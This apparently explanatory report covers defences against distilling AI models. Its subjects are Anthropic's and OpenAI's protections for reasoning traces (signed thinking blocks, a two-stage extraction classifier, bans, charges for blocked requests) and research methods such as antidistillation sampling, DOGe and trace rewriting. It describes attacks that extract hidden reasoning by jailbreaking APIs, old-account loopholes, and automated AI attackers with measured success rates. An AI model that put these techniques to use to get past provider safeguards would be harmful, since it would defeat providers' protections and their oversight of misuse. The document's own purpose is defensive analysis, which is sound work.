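The honeypot has little effect on attackers who don't take new topics from the answers. Against one who sent questions resembling normal use, it reduced agreement by only 0.9 points. MiniMax probably worked from prepared questions, and Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' questions, so a few extra topics in Claude's answers would not have changed what any of them asked next.

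## Hiding a model's reasoning: Anthropic's 2026 defences

A provider that can't recognise every distiller can still limit what they copy, and the reasoning trace is the most important output to withhold. The defences Anthropic described on October 12, 2026 centred on protecting Claude's reasoning traces. The company's early evidence suggested that these defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

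### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Suppose a website crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe, and its owner asks a model to fix it. The answer may be one changed line of code, but the reasoning trace may run to several pages as the model lists possible causes, tests the most likely one, rules it out, and tries another. A summary of the trace would name the cause and leave out most of these steps.

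A student trained only on the changed line has to learn to go directly from the reported problem to the fix. Training on the reasoning trace can teach it how to look for the fault. Because the training loss has a term for every token, a long trace also gives the student far more to learn from on each problem, including the points where the teacher noticed a mistake and backtracked.

Anthropic says transcripts of Claude's reasoning are the most valuable kind of data for a distiller (quoted in The Tribune, *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*). The Frontier Model Forum considers reasoning extraction one of the most urgent forms of distillation.

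### From open traces to encrypted ones

OpenAI hid its models' reasoning traces by default from early on. When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of obtaining them by jailbreaking the API, which means prompting a model in ways that defeat its restrictions. Google at first showed users Gemini's full traces, then quickly hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Prominent early research on reasoning had relied on Gemini's traces, so hiding them deprived academics as well as distillers of data. Users who see only a summary also have less information for checking how a model reached its answer. Developers of open reasoning models still show the traces in full.

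Hiding the reasoning is harder than leaving it off the screen, because a model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning, for example to decide what to try after running a test. OpenAI therefore encrypts the reasoning before sending it to the customer's software, so the customer can't read it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the software returns the encrypted reasoning with each new request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it.

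Distillers tried to extract these hidden traces in the summer of 2026. OpenAI recorded a campaign that began at a low volume on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, with 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users. That is about four requests per user, far too few for a limit on individual accounts to stop them. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by July 28. It attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but was not sure that all the operators belonged to the same group, and it did not say how many requests succeeded.

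In August 2026 researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from leading companies' models, and the providers changed their systems in response.

### What full reasoning adds to a student

To measure the value of the traces, Anthropic trained a student on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem by changing the project's code so that it passes a set of tests. The student scored 80.4 per cent after training on Opus 4.8's full reasoning and 71.8 per cent after training on summaries.

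The 8.6-percentage-point difference amounts to 43 problems. If each student tried every problem once, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 comparisons, although repeating the training could also shift the scores. The experiment is good evidence that full traces teach programming better than summaries do, at least for this student and this stage of training.

It is weaker evidence of how much hiding the traces hinders a distiller, because that depends on how capable the student was before it was trained on Claude's outputs. The table shows the effect for three hypothetical starting scores.

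| Score before distillation | Gain from summaries | Gain from full reasoning | Share of the full gain that summaries provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.8 points | 30.4 points | 72% |
| 60% | 11.8 points | 20.4 points | 58% |
| 70% | 1.8 points | 10.4 points | 17% |

A distiller that saw only summaries of the reasoning traces would still get most of the benefit if its student model were weak, but almost none if the student were already good at programming. A large Chinese developer would probably start with a strong model, so the traces would matter more to it than to a beginner.

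#### OpenAI's version of the experiment

OpenAI ran a similar comparison on programming and defensive cybersecurity. It trained two versions of the same pretrained student. One learned from what users normally see, which OpenAI lists as final responses, reasoning summaries, and the model's interactions with tools. The other learned from the exact traces.

After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better, in line with Anthropic's result. OpenAI then trained both students further. After this, the student with the exact traces did better only with the most computing power OpenAI tested, and did worse with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the further training was reinforcement learning and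 the computing power was the amount available while answering. The student with the exact traces may have done worse because it had learned to reason at length and did badly when it had to stop early.

This matters for the SWE-bench result because serious developers keep training after supervised fine-tuning. If Lambert is right that distillation mainly prepares a model for a long period of reinforcement learning, some of the 8.6 points could disappear by the time a company releases its model. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that protecting the traces can limit how much hacking ability a student model gains.

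#### The case of Z.ai

Both companies say they protect reasoning for safety as well as commercial reasons. A provider can refuse to help with a cyberattack, but a student model can learn much of the same skill from the provider's harmless programming work, and the student's developer may not add comparable safeguards.

Anthropic gives the example of Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, which it says extracted hacking capabilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune, a US assessment rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations and found that it could build a working attack from start to finish. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, said more cautiously that Z.ai had attempted to distil Claude. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

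The assessment shows that GLM-5.3 is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it cannot show how much of the model's skill came from Claude. Z.ai also trained it on other material, and only a comparison with a version trained without American models' outputs could show how much each source contributed.

### Preserved thinking

Anthropic's first defence restricts what customers can do with Claude's reasoning after Claude has produced it. Claude's API returns reasoning in "thinking blocks", each with a signature, a code that lets Anthropic check the block when a customer sends it back. Under a system called preserved thinking, introduced with Claude Fable 5.1, the API makes two checks before a model can use an old block. Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, describes both.

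The API first checks whether the current model may read the block. Newer models can generally read the reasoning of older ones, but not the other way round. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that the older models have weaker protections. The table lists some combinations.

| A conversation moves from | To | Does the new model see the earlier reasoning? |
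|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Yes, on Anthropic's own API |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | No |
| Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | No |

If the model may not read a block, the API leaves it out and carries on without an error.

The API then checks that everything before the block is unchanged since Claude wrote the block. This covers the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools the model can use, and all earlier messages. If any of it has changed, the block and every later one become invalid. The developer can choose whether the API rejects the request or removes the invalid blocks and continues.

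Claude Sonnet 5.5 also limits reuse of a reasoning trace to the organisation that made the original request.

#### Old accounts

The rule about which models can read a block applies to all accounts. The check for changes is automatic only for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, and older accounts have to opt in. Anthropic presumably exempted older accounts to avoid breaking existing customers' software, but the exemption gives resellers a reason to keep or steal them. The gap should narrow with time, since any new account a reseller opens to replace a banned one will have the check.

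Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't check for changes at all, which spares its vetted customers some trouble.

#### What honest developers have to change

Many customers notice no change, because Anthropic's own apps and its Claude Code programming tool already handle the blocks correctly. So does any software that only adds new messages to the end of a conversation.

Other developers have to rewrite their programs because their ordinary ways of managing a long conversation change something that came before Claude's reasoning. Some put today's date in the standing instructions, so a conversation that runs past midnight fails the check. Others shorten old search results or program outputs to save space, add a tool partway through, or insert a reminder and later delete it. Anthropic offers substitutes for some of these practices. For example, a developer can have Anthropic's servers condense the conversation,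 and the check then starts from the condensed version.

A developer with an old account may not notice the problem, because the program works normally on that account but gives errors to customers who run it with newer ones. Anthropic provides a test setting that shows which blocks would fail.

Developers can avoid the errors by never sending the reasoning back, but Claude then has to continue without it. They can't turn the reasoning off in Opus 5.5, which always reasons before it answers (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026).

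Switching models mid-conversation also hides the first model's reasoning from the second. To save money, some companies use an expensive model for the hard steps of a task and a cheaper one for the rest. If Fable 5.1 plans a repair and Opus 5.5 takes over, Opus receives the messages but not the thinking behind the plan. The same happens when a safety filter stops Fable and an older model answers instead. If the developer keeps the thinking blocks, Fable can use them again when the conversation returns to it.

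OpenAI adopted a similar design for GPT-6.2 in November. OpenAI's design ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, discards the reasoning that follows an edited message, and stops older models from reading the reasoning.

### The two-stage classifier

Preserved thinking covers earlier reasoning, but a distiller can also try to make the model reveal its reasoning in its answer. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to look for open or indirect requests for the full reasoning. Anthropic says internal and external teams attacked the classifier, and that the company fixed the weaknesses they found.

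In a typical two-stage design, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more careful one. The provider blocks a request only if both object. As an illustration, suppose the first stage wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary requests and the second wrongly confirms 4 per cent of those. The combined false-positive rate is

0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 0.08 per cent

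The provider gains this accuracy but misses more attacks. If each stage catches 95 per cent of the extraction requests that reach it, together they catch about 90 per cent.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but mistaken blocks could still outnumber correct ones where extraction is rare. They probably most often affect people with good reasons to ask how Claude reached a conclusion, such as teachers, auditors and AI researchers.

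Anthropic also describes the system as "roughly as robust" as its filters against bioweapons, in a statement quoted by The Straits Times. That level of robustness should be more useful against distillation, because a distiller wants millions of responses, while one leaked answer could be enough to help someone build a weapon. Letting through one request in a thousand would be worrying in a filter against bioweapons, but a distillation filter with the same failure rate would still stop most campaigns.

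### Bans and charges

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after an operation began, according to KultureGeek. It caps the usage of persistent abusers.

At the Alibaba campaign's average pace, an account banned after two hours would have sent only about two requests, yielding 20,000 to 50,000 tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. If the account cost $20 to replace, the ban would add $400 to $1,000 to the price of each million tokens, compared with $1.20 to $3 at the rates of the February campaigns. The operators could send requests much faster, but that would make the accounts easier to spot. These figures apply only to the quickest bans.

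Since September 24 Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. It does this only where it puts the filter's error rate below 0.1 per cent. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive:

cost per successful extraction = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If an attempt costs 5 cents and one in 100 succeeds, each success costs $5. If blocked attempts were free, each success would cost 5 cents. Charging for blocked attempts therefore matters most when the filters already work well. It matters much less to a reseller who pays with stolen credit cards.

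If Anthropic wrongly blocks one request in 1,000 and charges the normal price for it, honest customers waste about 0.1 per cent of their spending on average. A customer whose legitimate work keeps triggering the filter could waste a much larger share.

The defences cost Anthropic money too. It says it has turned away revenue from trillions of tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. That volume is several times larger than the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns combined. Some of the lost traffic probably came from the resellers' ordinary customers.

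### How far extraction has fallen

Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99 per cent comes from measurements of its own platform, where it found that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. No independent auditor has confirmed this.

The measure covers only reasoning, so a distiller could lose almost all access to Claude's traces and still collect as many finished answers, programs and grades as before. The remaining output has value for distillation, since a student model trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent in Anthropic's own experiment.

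The range is also wide, since a 90 per cent cut leaves a distiller with ten times as much data as a 99 per cent cut. At Lambert's rate, the Alibaba campaign collected 288 to 720 billion tokens of all kinds. A 90 per cent cut would leave 29 to 72 billion, still several times the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimated for R1's fine-tuning set. A 99 per cent cut would leave 3 to 7 billion, about as much as R1 used.

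Undetected extraction could also distort the figure. Write D for the amount Anthropic detects and U for the amount it misses, with 0 for before the defences and 1 for after:

true reduction = 1 − (D₁ + U₁) ÷ (D₀ + U₀)

Suppose detected extraction fell from 100 units to 1, a drop of 99 per cent. The table shows the true reduction under four assumptions about what Anthropic missed.

| Missed before | Missed after | True reduction |
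|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 50 | 66% |
| 10 | 40 | 63% |

In the last row, the measured fall is larger than the true fall because some distillers switched to methods that Anthropic couldn't see. The measured fall can also be smaller than the true one. If Anthropic used to miss half of all extraction and now misses none, a measured fall of 90 per cent would be a true fall of 95 per cent. An error of this kind is a real possibility because Anthropic has improved its detection.

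If distillation falls on Anthropic's platform, it may rise elsewhere, because a distiller who finds Claude too difficult to distil can switch to another company's model, perhaps as quickly as MiniMax switched to a new Claude. OpenAI reported in November that it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace had risen markedly over the summer. That increase began before Anthropic's newest defences, so they can't have caused all of it.

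Another reason for caution is that the defences were new. When Anthropic published its figures, the check for edited conversations had been in force for six weeks and the charges for less than three. The Alibaba campaign had lasted more than six weeks. Anthropic acknowledged that the system had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt. The 90 to 99 per cent figure therefore measures the defences against methods that distillers had mostly developed for the old system.

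OpenAI tried to anticipate better attacks by having six AI models search for ways to extract reasoning and adjust their methods as they went. Attacks on the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, as OKDiario reported.

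If attempts succeed independently, an attacker would need about 500 tries for each success at a 0.2 per cent success rate, up from about two at 54 per cent. That would severely hinder the collection of millions of traces. However, a real attacker would settle on the method that worked best, so the average across many attacks could be low even if one of them still worked often enough to make extraction practical.

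## Antidistillation sampling and other changes to word choice

Some researchers have tried to leave a model's reasoning visible but make it poor training material. A model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, so its owner can steer it towards the ones that would help least in training a student model. This is an output-altering defence, which makes answers less useful for training while keeping them useful to readers.

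The best-known example is antidistillation sampling. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, introduced it in *Antidistillation Sampling*, partly as an alternative to the restrictions that distillation encourages companies to adopt, such as summarising reasoning traces.

### How the method scores each word

The teacher's owner has to estimate how much each possible next word would harm a student that trained on it. The owner doesn't know which model a distiller will use, so it tests the words on a stand-in, a smaller model of its own. The owner also chooses a task to protect, such as mathematics. The stand-in has parameters θ and a loss ℓ(θ) on that task, where a higher loss means worse performance.

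Suppose the stand-in takes one small training step, of size η, on the word w. Its parameters become

θ⁺ = θ + η ∇log p(w; θ)

Here p(w; θ) is the probability the stand-in gives to w after the text so far. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The harm is the resulting increase in the task loss:

harm(w) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

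Calculating this directly would be far too slow. For every token the teacher writes, the owner would have to take a separate training step for each token in the vocabulary and test the stand-in on the whole task after each step.

The team avoided this with some calculus. When the training step is very small, the harm divided by the step size is close to the product of two gradients:

harm(w) / η ≈ ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(w; θ)

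The first gradient, g = ∇ℓ(θ), is the direction that makes the stand-in worse at the task fastest. It is the same for every word, so the owner can calculate it once and store it. The product also has a second interpretation: it gives the rate at which the probability of w changes as the stand-in moves in the direction g. The owner can measure that with two copies of the stand-in, one made slightly worse at the task and the other slightly better:

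H(w) = [log p(w; θ + εg) − log p(w; θ − εg)] / 2ε

This is called a finite difference, and ε is a small number such as 0.01. A word's harm score H is positive if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the better copy does. With ε = 0.01, a probability 2 per cent higher gives a score of about +1. Running each copy once gives scores for the whole vocabulary. The exact calculation gave similar results in the team's tests, but made generation about eight times slower.

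The teacher then picks its next word with probability

P(w) = (1/Z) · exp(log p_T(w) / τ + λH(w))

where p_T is the teacher's original probability, τ is the temperature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The owner sets the strength λ. At zero, the teacher writes as usual.

As an example, suppose the teacher is choosing between three words, with τ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| Word | Original probability | Harm score | Weight | New probability |
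|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | −1 | 0.60 × e^(−0.5) = 0.364 | 0.38 |
| now | 0.30 | +1 | 0.30 × e^(0.5) = 0.495 | 0.52 |
| next | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.100 | 0.10 |

"Now" becomes the likeliest word, and a reader would hardly notice. At λ = 1 its probability would rise to 0.72.

The rule can also produce nonsense, because it sets no minimum plausibility for a word. If a word has an original probability of one in 1,000 and a harm score of +10, a strength of 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 148, so the model could well choose it over a sensible word.

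### Results on maths problems

The team used a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B as the stand-in, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The main tests were GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and the harder MATH. For comparison, the team also raised the teacher's temperature, which makes its output more random but is not designed to harm a student.

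At a mild setting, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90 to 89 per cent and the student's from 65 to 56. Raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by one point did not hurt the student. At a stronger setting, the student did worse than it had before any distillation, while the teacher still scored 70 per cent. Raising the temperature alone had the same effect on the student only when it lowered the teacher's accuracy to 20 per cent.

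A teacher whose accuracy drops from 90 to 70 per cent gives three times as many wrong answers. Libon and colleagues set 70 per cent as the lowest accuracy at which the defence would be practical, and the defence removes the whole benefit of distillation only at that limit.

The student's loss on its training data fell normally, while its loss on other problems rose. A distiller who watched only the training loss would miss the damage, but would find it by testing the student on new problems.

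Published samples show how the writing changes as the strength increases. With the teacher at 82 per cent accuracy, a solution about a girl called Betty saving for a wallet reads normally until the end, where the name "Stingy Betty" appears. At about 71 per cent, another solution opens with a string of unrelated words and a refusal to help with painting prices, then solves the problem correctly. At 28 per cent, the solution to a problem about jaguars and beetles contains long stretches of broken English and Chinese.

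The jaguar solution still ends with the right answer, 1,080, so it counts as correct. Accuracy therefore understates the loss of quality for anyone who reads the reasoning. Kolter (2025), a member of the team, presented this loss as moderate in a talk about the method, which fits the first sample but not the other two.

### An independent test of the trade-off

A second group found the trade-off less favourable. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same three models, running it three times at each of four strengths. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rate the fluency of the teacher's reasoning out of 100. Before distillation, the student scored 43.5 per cent.

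| Teacher's sampling method | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
| Antidistillation, weakest | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| Antidistillation, second | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88 |
| Antidistillation, third | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
| Antidistillation, strongest | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |

Training on the teacher's ordinary outputs improved the student by 14 points. The weakest setting removed none of this gain, whereas Savani and colleagues reported a nine-point drop for a similar loss in the teacher's performance. The third setting removed about half the gain, but the teacher gave almost twice as many wrong answers. Only the strongest setting removed the whole gain. Dao and colleagues had some reason to prefer a weak result, because they were testing the method as a rival to their own, but they followed the original procedure closely.

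The protection also varied by subject. On MATH, the tested settings left the student at 13.1 to 14.0 per cent, compared with 14.1 under ordinary sampling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the strongest setting lowered the teacher from 70.0 to 62.3 per cent and the student from 51.2 to 43.6. The student had scored only 25.6 per cent before distillation, so it still got most of the benefit.

The group also checked by hand 50 of the defended teacher's GSM8K solutions, produced when its accuracy was about 79 per cent. Forty had the right answer, but nine of those had reasoning that was wrong, incomplete or inconsistent with the answer. The group did no similar check of the undefended teacher, so the defence may not have caused all of these faults. Even so, a correct answer with a faulty explanation would be of little use to a pupil using the model to learn maths.

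### Running costs and the choice of stand-in

The provider has to run the stand-in twice for every word the teacher generates. Savani and colleagues used a stand-in about half the teacher's size and estimated that the two runs doubled the computation. In the later test, a batch of 64 questions took 89 seconds instead of 26 and used about twice as much memory.

Slower generation explains only part of that delay. The defended teacher produced 465 tokens a second instead of 829, which implies that its answers were also about twice as long. Customers who pay by the token would pay roughly double.

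A provider could save money by using a smaller stand-in, but would have to readjust the strength. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that the teacher's accuracy fell to 21 per cent when researchers replaced the 3-billion-parameter stand-in with a model half its size and left the strength unchanged. Roughly halving the strength restored accuracy to 82 per cent.

The method assumes that whatever harms the stand-in will also harm the distiller's model. Dao and colleagues' results support this for small models. Between the weakest and strongest settings, a student identical to the stand-in lost 23 points on GSM8K and the Llama student lost 22. A student from Google's Gemma family lost only 9, although it started from a much lower score. The teacher lost 25 points over the same range, more than any of the students.

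All of these students had about 3 billion parameters or fewer. A company such as Moonshot or Alibaba would probably train a far larger student, and the experiments did not test whether a small stand-in can protect against one. The provider could use a larger stand-in, but it would have to run that model twice for every word it generated. The damage to the student may also be temporary, as *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues.

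### DOGe

A provider can avoid the extra computation during generation by training the teacher in advance to write text that harms students trained on it. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for "defensive output generation", does this by retraining only the teacher's last layer, which scores each token. After training, the teacher runs at its normal speed and needs no stand-in model.

The training has two aims. The teacher should keep giving correct answers, and its word probabilities should move away from those of a stand-in student. In simplified form, the loss for each word is

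L = L(answer) − β · m · D

L(answer) is the ordinary training loss, β sets the strength, and m is 1 for words in the reasoning and 0 for words in the final answer. D measures how far the teacher's probabilities q are from the stand-in's probabilities p:

D = Σₖ q(k) · log(q(k) / p(k))

For example, suppose the stand-in gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then D is about 0.04. If the teacher's probabilities change to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, D rises to about 0.19. Training lowers L, so it favours changes like this one.

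DOGe assumes, without measuring it, that words to which the stand-in assigns low probability are bad for students to learn from. That is questionable, because a teacher is worth copying only if it differs from the student. Li and colleagues offer a theorem that the method degrades students, but the theorem assumes that text written to diverge from the stand-in will also be hard for other students to learn from, so the case for DOGe depends on its experiments.

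One experiment retrained the same DeepSeek teacher for 100 steps on its own answers to GSM8K problems. The table shows how the scores changed, in percentage points. ARC tests science knowledge, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended teacher | +1.5 | +0.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama student, 1 billion parameters | −12.9 | −20.8 | −18.9 | −9.0 |
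| Gemma student, 1 billion parameters | −22.7 | −20.4 | −31.7 | −39.0 |

The stand-in was a Qwen model, so the harm appears to have carried over to two other model families with different vocabularies. It also spread to subjects that the defensive training had not covered. Adding a second stand-in changed the results by less than one point.

However, the figure with these results compares each student with the same model before distillation. A better comparison would be with a student trained on the undefended teacher's answers. Very small models can struggle to learn from long reasoning traces, so some of the loss might have occurred even without DOGe. The paper's main text also says that training the defence on general instructions instead of maths harms students more, but an appendix says it harms them slightly less.

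The strength of DOGe's defence is hard to set. At a third of the default value, it gave only modest protection. At about three times the default, the performance of both the teacher and the student fell to nearly zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a provider may need many training runs to find a good value.

Dao and colleagues had trouble reproducing the results with the original code. Some versions of the teacher scored only about 31 per cent on GSM8K. The usable ones scored 83 to 87 per cent, and students trained on their answers scored 55 to 57 per cent. The same student scored 57.5 per cent when trained on ordinary outputs, so the teacher lost accuracy for almost no protection. This student had 3 billion parameters, compared with 1 billion in the original paper, which may explain part of the difference, but the result makes the large drops in student accuracy in that paper look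 less dependable.

The defended text often contains hedging and repeated checks. Li and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge 30 samples from each of the four tests, and it classified between 19 and 31 per cent of them as unnatural. They took this as evidence that most of the changes are imperceptible. Customers might still notice if about a quarter of a model's explanations seemed strange, though the team did not report how often Gemini classified the undefended teacher's reasoning as unnatural.

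Unlike antidistillation sampling, DOGe can also protect a model whose weights the developer publishes, because it changes the weights. This protection is probably weak against a determined distiller, who could retrain the last layer.

### Later attempts to keep the text readable

Dao and colleagues' own method, CALA, combines the two approaches. They add a small adapter to the teacher's last layer and train it against a stand-in, so the stand-in isn't needed when customers use the model. To avoid nonsensical output, the training concentrates on the 50 most likely words at each point. With the teacher at about 80 per cent on GSM8K, the student scored 47.7 per cent, three points lower than with antidistillation sampling, and fluency was 88, compared with 65 for antidistillation sampling. A batch took 32 seconds, close to the undefended teacher's 26.

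CALA still makes the teacher less accurate as the protection increases, and it isn't the better defence against every student. At the two strongest settings, antidistillation sampling harmed a Qwen student more than CALA did. This may be because antidistillation sampling used that same model as its stand-in for the student.

Other researchers have tried to change less of the text or change it less often. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) targets only a few influential parts of each reasoning trace, to make the defence harder to notice. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) adjust the teacher's internal activity to change its writing style, but only for requests considered malicious. Most customers therefore receive unaltered output, but the defence depends on the provider recognising distillers. Another approach is to rewrite the reasoning after the teacher finishes it.

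### Transforming the probabilities that some APIs return

The methods above change the text a student learns from. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses distillers who train on the teacher's scores for every possible next word.

Consider the prompts "The cat slept on the" and "She unrolled her yoga". The next word could be "mat" in both, but the runners-up might be "rug" and "sofa" in the first and "towel" and "blanket" in the second. Someone who saw only "mat" could not tell which prompt it followed, while someone who saw all the scores probably could. The team measures this extra information with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

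I(X; Z | Y)

X is the input, Z is the teacher's list of scores, and Y is the correct next word. The quantity is how much Z reveals about X to someone who already knows Y. It would be zero if the API revealed only the correct word.

To reduce it, the provider multiplies the scores by a matrix M before turning them into probabilities:

Z′ = MZ, where M = E + AB

E is the identity matrix, which leaves the scores unchanged, and A and B are narrow matrices that the provider trains. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a full matrix would contain 22.5 billion numbers, but A and B together contain only 9.6 million at the width the team chose. They add about 0.1 per cent to the model's parameters, so running the defence takes little extra computation.

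The amount of information is too hard to calculate for a language model, so the team trains the matrix with a substitute:

L = −log p′(Y) + λ · cos(g, g′)

The first term keeps the probability of the correct word, p′(Y), high. In the second, g is the direction in which training on the original scores would move a stand-in student's parameters, and g′ is the direction for the transformed scores. Their cosine is 1 when the directions match and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. During training, the cosine fell from 1 to about −0.2, an angle of roughly 102 degrees, so the transformed scores pushed the stand-in slightly backwards.

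Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying by a matrix can never increase the conditional mutual information, but they don't show that their matrix reduces it. A matrix of the form E + AB is almost always invertible, so multiplying by it preserves all the information. The defence more likely works by misleading the usual training procedure, and a distiller who discovered the matrix could undo its effect. Unlike Caliber's random noise, though, that effect doesn't average out when a distiller repeats a question.

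The team tested the matrix on teachers from the Qwen and Llama families. The table shows the results for standard distillation into a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters. The student also trained on correct answers from the dataset, as it might if the distiller had its own data.

| Test | Correct answers only | With original scores | With transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.8% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
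| MATH-500 | 31.8% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
| MMLU | 52.6% | 55.3% | 54.0% |

On the two maths tests, the student would have scored higher without training on the defended teacher's outputs, but on MMLU it kept half the benefit of distillation. The teacher's score on MATH-500 fell by 3.4 points, from 53.8 to 50.4 per cent, while the students' scores fell by an average of 5.6 points.

The harm carried over only partly to students other than the stand-in. Across four distillation methods on GSM8K, the stand-ins lost an average of 8.8 points and the other students 4.5. On MATH-500 the losses were closer, at 6.6 and 5.6 points. Every student came from the same family as its teacher, because these methods compare scores token by token and need a shared vocabulary. The experiments therefore don't show how much the harm would carry over to an unrelated model.

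A distiller can also ignore the scores and train on the text, which the team says remains fluent and correct. At best, then, the method removes the advantage of having the scores. A provider can do this more simply by not returning them, as many already do.

The matrix would mainly help a provider whose customers need the scores, for example to judge how confident the model is in an answer. The team tested whether the teacher still chose correct answers but did not test whether its probabilities still reliably indicated its confidence, so those customers could receive fluent, accurate text with misleading probabilities.

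## Rewriting and watermarking reasoning traces

Antidistillation sampling alters a reasoning trace while the teacher generates it. A provider can instead let the teacher finish and have a second model rewrite the trace before the customer sees it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to make traces harder to learn from and to hide a watermark in them that would later show up in a student trained on them.

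*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes an earlier method that made lighter changes, removing the teacher's remarks to itself and putting each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that led to it. Its developers reported that it worked against student models with up to 32 billion parameters, but Ma and colleagues consider its effect limited.

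### Two ways to rewrite a trace

In the instruction-based version, a large language model rewrites the finished trace according to a short instruction. The simplest instruction is to make the trace unhelpful for distillation but keep the final answer.

The team then had another model search for a better instruction. Over five rounds it produced about 30 candidates, using the scores of earlier ones as a guide. To score a candidate, the team used it to rewrite solutions to 100 school maths problems, trained three small stand-in students on the results, and measured how much accuracy they lost:

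score = average of (accuracy after normal traces − accuracy after rewritten traces)

The winning instruction is to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that a non-specialist would struggle to follow. An invented example shows the kind of change it produces.

| Version | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|
| Original | Each box holds 12 pens. Maya buys 3 boxes, so she has 3 × 12 = 36. She gives away 10, which leaves 36 − 10 = 26. The answer is 26. |
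| Rewritten | The aggregate inventory is the product of container multiplicity and unit capacity, whence 3 × 12 = 36. Deducting a disbursement of cardinality 10 yields the residual 36 − 10 = 26. The answer is 26. |

The gradient-based version uses calculus instead of an instruction to alter the reasoning trace, and leaves the answer unchanged. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method works out which way to move each number to raise a stand-in student's loss, moves it by 0.08, and repeats this ten times. No number can move more than 0.25 from its starting value. For example, a number that starts at 0.50 might move to 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74, then stop at 0.75. Finally, the method replaces each altered embedding with the real token whose embedding is closest.

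Ideally, the method would alter the trace so that a student trained on it has a higher loss on new problems. This requires estimating how the trace changes the student, which takes a lot of compute. A variant that needs less compute makes the trace itself harder for the stand-in to predict, on the assumption that such text is also harder to learn from. Both variants harmed students less than the instruction-based version did, and the team did not investigate why.

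### Effects on the student and the teacher

In the main tests, the teacher was the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Savani and colleagues used, and the rewriter was OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b. The table shows students' GSM8K scores after training on normal traces, traces rewritten with the winning instruction, or final answers alone.

| Student | Normal traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
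|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

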